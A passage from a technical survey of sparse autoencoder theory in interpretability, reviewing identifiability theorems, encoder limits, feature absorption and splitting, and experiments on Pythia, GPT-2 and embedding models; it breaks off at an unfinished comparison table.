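This equals zᵢ for a range of values of zᵢ and zⱼ only if (WD)ᵢᵢ = 1, (WD)ᵢⱼ = 0 and bᵢ = 0. Since the same holds for every pair, WD would have to be the m × m identity matrix. But the activations have only n dimensions, so WD has rank at most n, and no such encoder exists when there are more atoms than dimensions.

O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2024 that a one-step encoder cannot fully recover the sparse latent variables even in problems that sparse optimization can solve. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap because the encoder applies one learned function to all inputs instead of running a separate search for each.

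For the three atoms at 120° to each other, non-negative codes with two active atoms are unique. Atom 1 should be active for every point within 120° of it on either side, a wedge of 240°, but a ReLU unit is active only on one side of a straight line, so it covers at most 180° and misses part of the wedge. If W = Dᵀ, the coefficients are also wrong. The observation 3d₁ + 2d₂ gives the code (2, 0.5, 0) instead of (3, 2, 0), because each active atom's computed coefficient includes a negative contribution from the other.

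An encoder can correct this by making several passes. Gregor and LeCun proposed a network of this kind in 2010, and Nelson and colleagues adapt it to SAEs. It starts from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0 and repeats

z⁽ᵗ⁾ = σ(Sz⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + W(h − b)),

where training learns the matrix S. In the example, S = I − DᵀD cancels the interference between the atoms found so far. The two coefficients go from 2 and 0.5 after one pass to 2.25 and 1.5 after two, and reach 2.94 and 1.91 after five.

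### The round-trip condition

Song and colleagues try to show that training a TopK SAE produces a dictionary D with unique codes. Let E be the encoder, and suppose that E(Dz) = z for every k-sparse code z. If two k-sparse codes have the same reconstruction, E returns the same output for both, so the codes are equal. The dictionary therefore has spark above 2k.

Song and colleagues derive this round-trip condition from two properties of the trained SAE. It reconstructs every training input without error, and every possible k-sparse code is the code of some training input. No finite data set satisfies the second property, because there are infinitely many such codes. They suggest that diverse data can approximate it.

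A more basic problem is that the condition requires the encoder to recover every k-sparse code exactly, which a one-step encoder cannot do when k is at least 2 and the dictionary is overcomplete. The encoder in the proof outputs the k inner products with the largest magnitudes, so it could meet the condition only if every pair of atoms were perpendicular, which is impossible in an overcomplete dictionary. The theorem is valid, but it applies to SAEs under superposition only when k = 1.

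It therefore cannot explain the consistency that Song and colleagues measured. On synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE. Two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE did little better than chance. The Gaussian coefficients took both signs. If the TopK encoder in the experiment kept signs, as the one in the proof does, part of its advantage may have come from handling negative coefficients. Agreement between runs rose with recovery and ended at a similar level.

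On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms, the MCC between TopK runs was about 0.80. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so this value is attainable but may not be typical of SAEs.

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICLR 2026) bounds the error in an SAE's codes from above and below. The upper bound depends on sparsity and the coherence of the dictionary. The lower bound comes from instability in how the encoder and decoder act on codes, which can cause error even when the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact. The paper proposes a penalty to make codes more self-consistent, and reports better recovery on synthetic and real data. If self-consistency means that encoding a reconstruction returns the original code, the penalty pushes the SAE towards the round-trip condition. It could not make the condition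 hold for every code, but it could reduce the error on codes that occur in the data.

### Features that occur alone

One encoder pass can be enough to recover the feature activations if features never occur together. When only feature i is active, h = zᵢdᵢ, and multiplying by Dᵀ gives zᵢ in position i and zᵢ times the cosine between dᵢ and dⱼ in every other position j. If no two feature directions have a positive cosine, a ReLU sets every position except i to zero.

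*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a recovery theorem for an SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no bias or sparsity penalty. The theorem assumes that each feature is active independently with probability p. As p approaches zero, setting the encoder weights W to Dᵀ minimizes the loss, where D is the matrix that mixes the features into the input. The SAE then recovers the features, though possibly in a different order and with some latents unused.

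Both conditions are far from what researchers expect in language models. At most 2n vectors in n dimensions can have no positive cosines between them, so a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 1,536 such features. The limit also requires that two or more features are almost never active together, which can fail even if each feature is rare. If 4,096 independent features are each active 1% of the time, about 40 are active on average, and the chance of at most one being active is about 10⁻¹⁶.

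When several features are active, Cui and colleagues show that the SAE's codes can be badly wrong. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first. But no method could do better from this observation alone, because the observation contains only the difference between the last two strengths.

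Their other example has strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 along three directions at 120°. The sparsest non-negative code for this observation is (0.4, 0.2, 0), which is already wrong because superposition has destroyed information. The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), a further loss caused by the encoder.

### Zero loss with the wrong features

Cui and colleagues also state that, with equal numbers of latents and features, the solution is unique in the limit of extreme sparsity. For ReLU SAEs, this seems to need another condition. Four features pointing north, south, east and west in a plane meet the theorem's conditions, because none of their pairwise cosines is positive. An SAE whose four latents are turned 45° from these features still reconstructs every point exactly, because each opposite pair of latents reproduces one coordinate of the plane, but none of its latents matches a feature.

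Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this problem more generally. They approximate the loss by a sum over features, each active alone. This approximate loss is zero exactly when

dᵢ = D̂σ(Wdᵢ) for every feature i,

where D̂ is the learned dictionary. The condition only requires that the latents together reproduce each feature, so they can split the work in many ways. Tang and colleagues show a case with four features in which the loss is almost zero and the learned directions match none of the true ones.

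But the approximate loss leaves out the sparsity penalty. In the example with four compass directions, a north feature of strength 1 activates two of the rotated latents at 0.71 each. The L1 norm of the code rises from 1 to 1.41, so even a small L1 penalty would favour the true features. A TopK SAE with k = 1 could not use the rotated solution. Zero reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence of recovery, and low error at a strict level of sparsity is better.

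The approximation is also guaranteed only when features are rarely active. Tang and colleagues prove that its error is at most n²Cp², where n here is the number of features, p is the probability that a feature is active, and C is the largest squared reconstruction error. They assume that p is at most 1/n, and at p = 1/n the bound equals C. Their benchmark has 1,000 features, each active about 1% of the time, which is ten times more often than the theorem allows.

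### Where training can get stuck

Even if the true features have the lowest loss, gradient descent may not find them. Tang and colleagues prove that their approximate loss is piecewise biconvex. As long as the set of features that activates each latent doesn't change, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder and in the encoder for a fixed decoder, but it may not be convex in both together.

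In a small example, the data has two perpendicular features and the SAE has two latents. One latent responds equally to both features, and the other is dead, meaning it never responds. For either feature, the SAE outputs (0.5, 0.5), which gives a total loss of 1. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss, provided the same latents stay active. Changing both can make the active latent specialize in one feature, but the loss stays at 1 throughout because reconstruction of the other feature worsens by the same amount. To reduce the loss, training needs some way to revive the dead latent.

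Tang and colleagues prove that such a partial minimum exists for every achievable division of features among latents in which at least one latent responds to several features. This explains how dead and mixed latents can persist, but it does not establish how often training ends in such a state. A partial minimum need not be a local minimum when the encoder and decoder change together, as they do in ordinary training.

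The benchmark results are more encouraging for TopK SAEs, which recovered 84.9% of the features. The benchmark has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and each SAE has 16,000 latents. A feature counts as recovered if some latent's encoder direction has an absolute cosine above 0.95 with it. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, and the cosine between a feature and its best match averaged only 0.21 for ReLU and 0.24 for JumpReLU. Random directions would reach about 0.15. Such a complete failure could be due to the training settings, since other researchers have found L1-trained SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs on a real language model.

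Tang and colleagues also propose feature anchoring, which ties some latents to feature directions the researcher already knows. With anchoring, recovery of the remaining features by TopK SAEs rose only to 87.6%. The paper also uses an existing technique that periodically restarts dead latents in directions the SAE reconstructs poorly. This lowered the final loss on Llama 3.1 8B, as the analysis of partial minima would suggest.

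### When the number of features is unknown

Most uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries of the same size. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow the rival dictionary to have any number of features. Their main conditions are:

- Coefficients are non-negative, and the number of active features per input stays bounded as the total number of features grows.
- Each feature has a substantial average strength when it is active.
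- Feature directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Among the inputs that contain feature i, the share that also contain feature j is well below 1/√n, for every pair and with n features in total.

Under these conditions, the smallest set of features is nearly unique. Any other decomposition that meets the same conditions either has the same directions, up to a small error, or replaces some of them with groups of directions whose positive combinations give the originals. The directions in the other decomposition must also be nearly perpendicular, so the theorem does not cover a feature that splits into several similar directions.

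The proof depends on finding, for each feature, a linear combination of the inputs that isolates it. Averaging the inputs that contain feature i shows roughly why this is possible. Feature i contributes to every term in the average, while any other feature has only a small share because it contributes to only a few terms.

The limit on co-occurrence is the hardest condition to meet in language. With n = 4,096 features, 40 of them active at random in each input, any one feature appears in about 0.95% of the inputs that contain another. The threshold, 1/√n, is 1.6%, so even random codes are not far below it. The feature for French would appear in 100% of the inputs that contain a feature for a particular French word, which violates the condition however rare both features are.

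### A training method with a guarantee

Chen and colleagues also prove that a particular training method finds the features. Each neuron starts in a random direction and has a fixed negative bias, so it responds strongly only to inputs that match its direction well. Each update moves it towards a weighted sum of those inputs. If the neuron starts close enough to one feature, most of the inputs it responds to contain that feature, and the next update brings it closer. After a bounded number of updates, every feature has at least one neuron that points in almost the same direction.

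The bias must be set so that neurons are active on between about 1/n and 1/√n of inputs, where n is the number of features. With 256 features, that is 0.4% to 6% of inputs. Neurons that are active too often respond to a blend of features.

The proof simplifies the problem by assuming that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, the activation function is a smooth version of ReLU, and the output weights are so small that neurons do not affect one another. The SAE must therefore have enough neurons that at least one starts near each feature by chance. For s active features of equal strength, the theorem requires at least about n^(1 + s/2) neurons, which is about a million for n = 256 and s = 3.

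Interaction between neurons reduces the number of neurons needed in practice. Once one neuron has learned a feature, the SAE's reconstruction includes it, so the remaining error no longer moves other neurons towards that feature. In simulations that allowed this interaction, the SAE recovered all the features with far fewer neurons than the theorem requires. With 256 features and 2,048 neurons, recovery dropped sharply as the co-occurrence share approached 1/√n, which matches the theory's prediction.

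For language models, Chen and colleagues use a more flexible method, group bias adaptation, which divides the neurons into groups with different target frequencies and adjusts their biases during training. The recovery theorem covers only one group with a fixed bias. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the full method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity and learned more consistent features. L1 training gave still more consistent features in three of four comparisons, but worse reconstruction.

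### Stable atoms, unstable codes

The theories of Cui, Tang and Chen all assume that true features exist. Nelson and colleagues instead ask when two separately trained SAEs must agree, which researchers can test on any network.

Agreement between dictionaries is not enough. Suppose that both SAEs learn the same four atoms in a plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89).

The observation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes have two active atoms and reconstruct the observation exactly. If one encoder always uses the first pair and the other always uses the last pair, the SAEs have the same dictionary but share no active features.

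Nelson and colleagues extend this construction to any k from 2 up to the number of dimensions, provided there are at least k + 2 atoms. In their proof, all the atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so the dictionary is highly redundant. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary can have unstable codes, but not that this is common in trained SAEs.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) constrains every possible set of 2k atoms, so it rules out dictionaries with nearly parallel atoms. Nelson and colleagues replace it with the approximate restricted isometry property (aRIP), which constrains only the sets that the data produce. For two inputs drawn at random, U is the set of atoms active in either code. The dictionary satisfies aRIP with constant δ if, for almost all such pairs, the RIP inequality holds for every vector v that is zero outside U. Nearly parallel atoms are therefore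 allowed if they never appear in U together. The property gives no guarantee for inputs from a different distribution.

The measure is the average of (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of inner products between the atoms in U. For atoms of length one, this equals the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in U, averaged over all atoms in U. It is about 0.10 for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions.

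This average can be small even when the theorem's δ is large, because δ depends on the worst eigenvalue. If two of the 80 atoms were identical, the average would rise by only about 0.025, but the property would fail completely. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the average deviation rather than the largest. To save computation, they also use the 2k largest encoder outputs for a single input instead of comparing many pairs of inputs. These outputs tend to include the atoms most likely to interfere.

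### When two SAEs must agree

The near-identifiability theorem allows some reconstruction error. It assumes that both SAEs satisfy aRIP with δ below 1, that the inputs are bounded, and that three further conditions hold:

1. For every atom, there are two observed supports that have only this atom in common. No two atoms always occur together.
2. On every observed support, the coefficients vary in all k dimensions.
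3. The reconstruction error is at most ε for almost every input, and ε is small enough.

The atoms and codes of the two SAEs then match up to order and sign, with errors that shrink to zero as ε does.

The proof follows that of Hillar and Sommer's theorem. It uses observations that share a support in both SAEs to match subspaces, then finds the atoms where subspaces intersect. Because of reconstruction error, the matched subspaces only nearly coincide. The aRIP condition keeps subspaces from meeting at very small angles, where a tiny error could move the intersection far. Once the atoms match, the same condition limits the difference between the codes.

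After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This exposed a gap in the original proof, which assumed varied observations on each support of the first SAE but also required those observations to share a support in the second. A stronger condition on how the coefficients vary repairs the argument. The Lean version covers the main argument without probabilities. It also shows that the codes don't need to be least-squares optimal, which the original theorem had assumed.

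The allowed error is extremely small. With δ and k as above, the theorem requires

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)),

where ζ measures how varied the coefficients are and α is a number between 0 and 1 that decreases as δ grows. For k = 40 and inputs of length one, this is at most about 0.007, even for a perfectly conditioned dictionary. The value of ζ that the repaired proof guarantees shrinks with the number of possible supports, so the provable limit is far lower still. On Pythia-160M, the typical error of the best SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained was about 0.38.

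The theorems so far differ in whether they assume true features and in what they conclude about them.

| Theorem | Assumes true features? | Main conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | No | Encoding any decoded k-sparse code returns it | Codes are unique for the learned dictionary |
| Cui and colleagues | Yes | Features almost never occur together; no positive cosines | The true dictionary minimizes the loss |
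| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Features almost never occur together; no sparsity penalty | Zero loss does not imply recovery |
| Chen and colleagues, uniqueness | Yes | Rare co-occurrence; nearly perpendicular directions | Features are nearly unique, up to splitting |
| Chen and colleagues, training | Yes | Also random directions, a fixed bias and a very wide SAE | Training finds every feature |
| Nelson and colleagues | No | aRIP; varied supports and coefficients; tiny error | Two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes |

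### Testing the identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues use their analysis to design a modified TopK SAE, which they call the identifiable SAE. They make three changes, one at a time. First, signed TopK keeps the k entries with the largest magnitudes, whether positive or negative. Second, a penalty improves the conditioning of the dictionary, as measured by the average above. Third, an encoder with five passes replaces the one-step encoder.

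They trained every version on 768-dimensional inputs, with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. The synthetic inputs came from 4,096 random atoms without noise, and the real ones came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. The table gives the squared reconstruction error for inputs of length one and the agreement between runs. For the last column, they used the same learned dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit.

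| Data and SAE | Squared error | Atom similarity | Support overlap | Overlap with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic, signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, with penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, with penalty and five passes | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
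| Pythia, signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia, with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia, with penalty and five passes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

On synthetic data, the full method is almost perfectly stable. Most of the rise in atom similarity comes from allowing negative coefficients, a change the test favours because the true coefficients had both signs. An ordinary TopK SAE would have needed two opposite atoms for each feature, or 8,192 in total, so its score of 0.606 reflects a mismatch with the data as well as instability. Comparing one pass with five is fairer and shows a large amortisation gap. With signed codes and the penalty, support overlap rises from 0.487 with one pass to 0.997 with five.

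The penalty did not help here because random atoms are already well conditioned. When the true atoms came in clusters, the penalty raised the support overlap from 0.393 to 0.497, and the five-pass encoder raised it further to 0.873.

The theorem's limit on error is stricter than these runs needed. They agreed almost perfectly with a squared error of 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about 0.03, several times the most that the theorem could allow.

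On Pythia, the five-pass encoder again had the lowest error, but its supports were slightly less stable than those of ordinary TopK. Two runs of the full method shared about 22 of their 40 active features, compared with 23 for TopK and 31 for signed TopK. After matching, however, the distance between two runs' codes was 0.297 of their average length for the full method, compared with 0.492 for TopK. The full method's runs therefore differed mainly in features with small coefficients.

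On DINOv2, a vision model, the five-pass encoder similarly had the lowest error and the lowest support overlap, 0.356. Signed codes raised overlap only slightly on this model, from 0.519 to 0.524, so the large gain on Pythia may not carry over to other networks.

### Why a better encoder did not help

Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation. The five-pass encoder can represent good codes, since it achieves the lowest error, but different runs converge to different solutions. They also mention that 4,096 atoms may be too few.

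The data could be another reason. The synthetic inputs have an exact solution with 4,096 atoms and 40 active features, so a better encoder brings every run closer to the same answer. Nobody knows whether Pythia's activations have such a solution. If they don't, many dictionaries and codes may fit about equally well, and a more flexible encoder would give each run more ways to reduce its error. A one-step encoder works well only with atoms it can detect with a single projection, which might make runs more alike.

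The results for matching pursuit are consistent with this explanation. On Pythia and DINOv2, unlike on synthetic data, its codes were less stable than the SAE's own in every version. A stronger search should produce less stable codes when many codes are nearly tied, because small differences between two dictionaries can then change which code it selects. But matching pursuit is a greedy method, so its own mistakes could also explain the instability.

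On Pythia, the conditioning penalty lowered the average squared deviation of the eigenvalues from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the level of random atoms, and raised the overlap for matching pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472. But the SAE's own overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.526, so its one-step encoder did not benefit from the better dictionary.

Given results like these, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features. It also recommends reporting how stable the features are across random seeds, along with reconstruction error.

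Greater stability did not make the features clearly more useful either. Nelson and colleagues tested how well the Pythia SAEs' features identify known concepts, and all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909. Ordinary TopK did best at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier by switching features off, scoring 0.381, compared with 0.330 for signed TopK and 0.293 for the full method. Nelson and colleagues point out that this test may favour TopK, because a coefficient of zero has a clearer meaning when coefficients cannot be negative.

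## What does a sparse dictionary learn when its size is wrong or features form a hierarchy?

Most recovery theorems for SAEs assume that the dictionary has enough atoms for all the features, and that any feature can occur without any other. Both assumptions are doubtful for language models, because nobody knows how many features a layer contains, and many concepts are nested (every labrador is a dog, for example).

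In feature splitting, a broad feature divides into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, mentions a small SAE with one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger SAE instead had separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

Absorption happens within a single dictionary, when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Shi and colleagues describe an example that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. A feature for words beginning with S matched that category well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But it did not activate on the word "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35, and it rose with the size of the dictionary and the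 sparsity of the codes. The rate depends on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and the tests covered only first letters.

### Why sparsity favours absorption

Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions of length one, and each has strength 1 when present. Dogs appear in 10% of inputs, and labradors in 2%. One dictionary has an atom for each direction. A second dictionary keeps the dog atom but replaces the labrador atom with an equal blend of the two directions, scaled to length one.

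| | True atoms | Absorbing atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Code for another dog (8% of inputs) | dog = 1 | dog = 1 |
| Code for a labrador (2% of inputs) | dog = 1, labrador = 1 | blend = 1.41 |
| Average number of active coefficients | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Average L1 norm | 0.12 | 0.108 |

Both dictionaries have two atoms and reconstruct every input exactly, but the absorbing one has sparser codes by either measure. Its dog feature is now active only for dogs that are not labradors.

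Training can reach this solution gradually. If a fraction δ of the dog direction moves into the labrador atom, the L1 norm of the code for a labrador is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

Splitting can also reduce the number of atoms. If every pet is either a cat or a dog, the two atoms "pet and cat" and "pet and dog" need one coefficient per input, while three separate atoms for pet, cat and dog need two. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

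Features can split even when the data has no hierarchy. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 atoms had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two atoms, over a wide range of penalty weights. So finer features in a larger SAE are not by themselves evidence that the network distinguishes them.

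### A condition on angles and codes

Dorrell turns this argument into a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. The analysis uses an ideal learner with atoms of length one, non-negative coefficients, a bias vector and an L1 penalty with weight λ. It does not restrict the encoder or assume anything about how the data arose.

For two features with coefficients z₁ and z₂ and an angle θ between their atoms, we can derive the condition from a small change to the dictionary:

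1. Subtract εz₂ from z₁ on every input, and add ε times atom 1 to atom 2. The reconstruction stays the same.
2. Atom 2 is now longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ. Restoring its length increases z₂ by the same factor, so the average L1 norm changes by −ε(1 − cos θ) times the mean of z₂.
3. If feature 2 is sometimes active while feature 1 is off, z₁ would become negative there. To prevent this, raise z₁ on all inputs by ε times the largest such value of z₂, and let the bias cancel the effect.

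The change lowers the loss if the saving in step 2 exceeds the cost in step 3. Making the opposite change gives a second limit. At an optimum, therefore,

min z₂ ≤ (1 − cos θ) · mean z₂ ≤ max z₂,

where the minimum and maximum are over inputs with z₁ = 0, and the mean is over all inputs.

If feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "labrador", z₂ is zero whenever z₁ is zero. The maximum is then zero, so cos θ must be 1 and the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never has a distinct feature that turns on only while another is active. Weakening the penalty does not change this, because λ does not appear in the condition.

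The lower limit matters for features that are never off together. Suppose feature 2 has a mean of 1 and never falls below 0.5 while feature 1 is off. Then 1 − cos θ must be at least 0.5, so the atoms must be at least 60° apart. If they are closer, the dictionary can reduce its loss by mixing the two features.

Under Dorrell's full condition, for every feature d, some weighted average of the codes observed while d is off must equal (1 − cos θ) times the mean in every other coordinate. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for a local optimum.

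Mutually exclusive categories satisfy the condition easily. If their atoms are perpendicular, the condition holds as long as there are times when no category is active. If at least half of the time no category is active, the condition holds for any angles between the atoms. Splitting and absorption both replace a hierarchy, which cannot be optimal, with exclusive categories, which can be.

A similar condition applies to features that the dictionary leaves out. If it has an atom for dogs but none for labradors, the dog atom has to tilt towards the labrador direction. Chanin and colleagues describe a related effect called hedging, in which a dictionary with too few atoms merges correlated features because this reduces reconstruction error.

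### One atom for every ray

Splitting does not stop by itself as the dictionary grows, because a new atom can still lower the L1 penalty. Suppose an input lies at (3, 4) relative to the bias. Two unit-length atoms along the axes reconstruct it with coefficients 3 and 4, so its code has an L1 norm of 7. A new unit-length atom pointing straight at the input needs a coefficient of only 5.

Dorrell shows that with unlimited atoms, the best dictionary has one atom for each direction in which inputs lie from the bias, except that inputs within distance λ of the bias need none. As λ approaches zero, the best bias approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the inputs.

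This explains why SAEs often use two atoms pointing in opposite directions to represent a feature that is active on a large share of inputs. Data that vary along a single line form two rays from the median. If more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, the median is that value, so the data form only one ray and one atom is enough.

Dorrell also proves that adding an atom can lower the loss whenever some input has a reconstruction error longer than λ. At an optimum, the error has a component of exactly λ along each active atom, so it must be longer than λ if two different atoms are active. Further splitting can therefore lower the loss as long as any code has more than one active atom. Real SAEs are far from the limit, because activation vectors with continuously varying strengths lie on almost as many rays as there are vectors.

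### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell tested an SAE with 24,576 atoms from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the SAE's training data set, none of the 14 million ordered pairs of frequently active features violated the pairwise condition. Lowering the activity threshold raised the number of pairs to 77 million, still without a violation. There were no violations on English Wikipedia either.

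Violations appeared on German and French Wikipedia and on code. One feature responded to foreign words in English text, but on French Wikipedia it was active so often that a feature for words such as "as" and "like" never occurred without it. On OpenWebText, the features in such pairs almost always occurred separately.

Applying the same SAE to other layers had a less regular effect. There were 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. One broad feature accounted for 18 of the 22 at layer 6.

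The pairwise test is easy to pass. The quantity (1 − cos θ) · mean z₂ is never more than twice the mean of z₂. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, has a value 100 times its mean when active, so it passes if it is active on even one token where the other feature is off. For sparse features, the test detects little except perfect hierarchies. Finding none in the training data agrees with the theory, but it does not show that the SAE is close to an optimum. The failures on distant data are more useful in practice, as a warning that the features no longer represent what they did during training.

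### Atomic features

The ray limit suggests that every dictionary size gives different features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a much more optimistic conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that every activation vector is exactly Az, where A has M atoms and z has at most K active coefficients, all non-negative. They also assume the lower RIP bound for 2K-sparse vectors, which excludes nearly dependent sets of atoms.

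Their uniqueness theorem compares A with dictionaries of other sizes. The data must contain every combination of K atoms, with richly varying coefficients. Now suppose that a rival dictionary with m atoms and at most k active coefficients also reproduces the data exactly and satisfies the corresponding bound. Then:

- k cannot be smaller than K.
- If m = M and k = K, the rival has the same atoms and codes, up to order.
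- If m is smaller than M, k must be at least 2K.

Only the last result is new. Its proof connects each true atom to the rival atoms needed to reconstruct it. Any group of up to 2K true atoms is linearly independent, so reconstructing the group takes at least as many rival atoms. Any K true atoms also occur together in some inputs, so k or fewer rival atoms must be enough to reconstruct all K. If k is below 2K, these two facts imply that every true atom can be paired with a different rival atom, so m cannot be smaller than M.

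Hillar and Sommer's intersection argument also shows that a larger alternative dictionary with k = K must contain all the true atoms, and it can always represent the data without its extra atoms.

### The most prevalent features first

Exact reconstruction is unrealistic for a dictionary that is too small, so Peng and colleagues prove an approximate result they call the recovery principle. It applies to a dictionary with m < M atoms whose k equals the true K and whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also requires that whenever one feature is active, each other feature has at least some fixed chance of being absent.

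Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all but the m most prevalent features. The dictionary recovers feature i, in both direction and activity, if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M.

A dictionary that keeps only the m most prevalent atoms has squared error at most K · T(m), so the learned dictionary's error cannot be much larger. The learned dictionary must therefore accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain a very prevalent feature, and this determines the subspaces whose intersection is that feature's atom.

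As the number of atoms m grows, T(m) shrinks and the dictionary recovers more of the true features, starting with the most prevalent. But if the prevalence of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number guaranteed to be recovered grows only as √m. For 4,096 atoms, that is 64 times an unknown constant. Simulated SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues prove a similar result for hierarchies. Each family has a parent and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary then has one feature that is active when the parent is, and one for each child. The atoms themselves are not unique, because

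z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + t z_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − t a_p)

for any t. When t is positive, this tilts the child's atom but doesn't change which features are active.

Absorption corresponds to a negative t, and it can make the parent's coefficient negative. In the labrador example, both strengths were always 1, so t could reach −1. The theorem for hierarchies assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary separately. The parent is therefore sometimes much weaker than the child, which rules out exact absorption.

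### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two models that turn a text into a single vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The training data came from about 90 million texts. They called an atom persistent if every larger SAE had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

In the main experiment, k increased with SAE size, from 32 to 128. The table shows the share of persistent atoms in three of the smaller SAEs and the result of retraining them with k = 128.

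| Size and original k | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, k = 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096, k = 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768, k = 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the atoms at size 4,096 persist in all five larger SAEs. Even two Gemini SAEs of that size with different random seeds shared only 87% of their atoms, so changing the size caused little additional loss. The number of persistent Gemini atoms grows with SAE size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the theory predicts. In the larger SAEs, more prevalent features were more likely to persist.

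These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger SAEs keep replacing their features with narrower ones. But a similarity threshold of 0.7 could miss some splitting. An equal blend of perpendicular "pet" and "cat" atoms has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "cat" atom, and the two would be active on the same inputs, so this test would count them as the same feature.

SAEs trained on different data also had many atoms in common. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five mixtures of data sets, including pairs of mixtures with no data set in common. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components. Principal components are a weak baseline, because they can rotate freely when several directions have similar variance. But the SAE overlap is also far above chance, since a random direction in 3,072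 dimensions would almost never have a match at 0.7.

To test hierarchies, they looked for the single feature that best identified each category in three labelled sets: words by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and species by their place in the taxonomy. At every level, the average F1 score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. Larger SAEs have an advantage in this test because there are more features to choose from.

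In some cases, a parent feature disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. At size 512, the Gemini feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of the words beginning with "ab". This share fell to 24% at size 2,048, where a separate feature covered most of the "ab" words, and rose back to 95% at size 131,072.

### Does the parent return because of size or k?

The theory predicts that parent features will return in larger SAEs, but k increased along with size. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too small a k, so the parent's return is weak evidence for an effect of size.

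Their own example of cats and dogs supports the same conclusion. Suppose again that every feature has strength 1 when present. A single atom for the pet family has to blend all three directions. Two atoms, "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", reconstruct everything exactly. A third atom allows pet, cat and dog to be represented separately, but it cannot improve the reconstruction, so nothing in the loss favours this solution. A separate parent atom would help only if the parent's strength varied separately from those of its children.

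Much of the disagreement with Dorrell comes from how each theory treats sparsity.

| | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
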